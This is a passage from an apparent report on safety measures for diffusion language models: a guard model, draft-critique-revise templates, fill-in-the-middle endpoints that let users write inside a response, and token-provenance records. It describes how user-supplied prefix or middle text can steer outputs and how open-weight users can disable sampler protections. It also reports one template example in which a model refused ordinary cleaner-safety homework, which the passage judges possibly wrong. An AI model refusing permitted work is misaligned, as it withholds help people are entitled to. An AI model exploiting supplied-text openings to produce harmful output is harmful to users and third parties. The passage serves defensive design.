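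A separate checker can examine the complete response, whoever wrote it. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) turned LLaDA into such a checker, LLaDA-Guard. Most checkers learn to predict a one-word verdict, but LLaDA-Guard learns to reconstruct masked text given a safe or unsafe label. It had the best average rank on seven safety benchmarks, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better than that of Qwen3Guard, an existing checker.

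### Templates with a built-in safety check

Developers can also use supplied text to make a response safer. In Template Infilling, Lee and colleagues reserved three places in the response, labelled as a draft, a safety critique and a final safe response. The labels are fixed from the start, so the model can't skip the critique.

In one example, a user asked for help with chemistry homework about a dangerous mixture of household cleaners. The model explained the reaction in its draft, noted in its critique that the gas is toxic, and refused in its final response. In another, a user wanted a script for a prank call asking a friend for his password, and the model refused. The model refused neither request when the instruction to draft, critique and revise was placed at the start of the response. Without any guidance, it answered the first request and refused the second.

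Two examples can't show how often the template works. In the first, the draft remains in the output, so the refusal achieves nothing unless the application hides everything before the final response. Refusing may also have been wrong, since a warning not to mix the cleaners is ordinary safety advice. The critique also called the draft "biased" because the gas is harmful, which makes little sense.

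If the model can fill in its output in any order, it might settle on its final response before it writes the critique, just as LLaDA often settles on an answer before it writes the reasoning. A developer could prevent this by keeping the final response masked until the critique is complete. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

### Who can write into the response

A safety template is only reliable if users can't change it. In a hosted service, the provider decides which positions a customer can fill. Inception Labs sells access to diffusion models called Mercury. According to its *Introducing the Inception API*, Mercury Coder Small has one endpoint for chat and another for filling gaps. The second accepts text before the gap and, optionally, after it. *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion*, also from Inception Labs, describes this endpoint as designed for code editors.

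Even control over the opening words of a response can be a risk. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study that included eight commercial models, concluded that services that let users set those words urgently need safeguards.

There seem to be no published rules on who should be able to write in the middle of a response, but the way these models work suggests some. A provider could treat this access as a separate permission, give it to developers who need templates, and withhold it from their users by default. It could also run the same safety check on supplied text as on prompts, then check the completed response, because two harmless pieces of text may become harmful once the model connects them. Developers would need to be careful with templates that copy in a user's words, such as a name or a comment on a form, since this lets the user write into the response indirectly.

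These rules don't constrain someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they control every response position and can switch off sampler-based protections such as RAEC. A2D, MOSA and Recovery Alignment offer more protection here because they change the weights, although anyone who has the weights can train them further.

### Recording which tokens were supplied

The finished text doesn't show who wrote each token, so the sampler should save this information while it runs. For the pencil problem with the hint "36 − 9 =", part of the record might look like this:

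| Positions | Text | Written by | Denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | = 36 | Model | 2 |
| 6 | . | Model | 1 |
| 7–10 | 36 − 9 = | User | Before step 1 |
| 11 | 27 | Model | 1 |
| 12 | . | Model | 2 |

A record of which text was supplied and which the model wrote would need only one bit per position, or 32 bytes for a response of 256 positions. If the sampler can edit or remask tokens, the record should also show any supplied text that it changed.

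This has several uses, though no source sets them out. An investigator could tell whether the model wrote the harmful sentence in a response or only the words around it. Someone reading a worked solution could see that the answer was in place before the reasoning was written. Researchers who publish refusal rates could state whether the responses started empty. Developers who reuse old responses as training data could leave the supplied tokens out of the loss, as GRAFT does.

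Anthropic already runs a related check. Its API returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back as the conversation continues. Anthropic now verifies that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Anthropic says this is to stop people from copying its models' abilities, but the check also shows that a provider can tie text to the context it came from. A provider of diffusion models could similarly sign its record of supplied tokens, so that others could detect later changes. With an open-weight model, anyone relying on the record would have to trust the person running the sampler.
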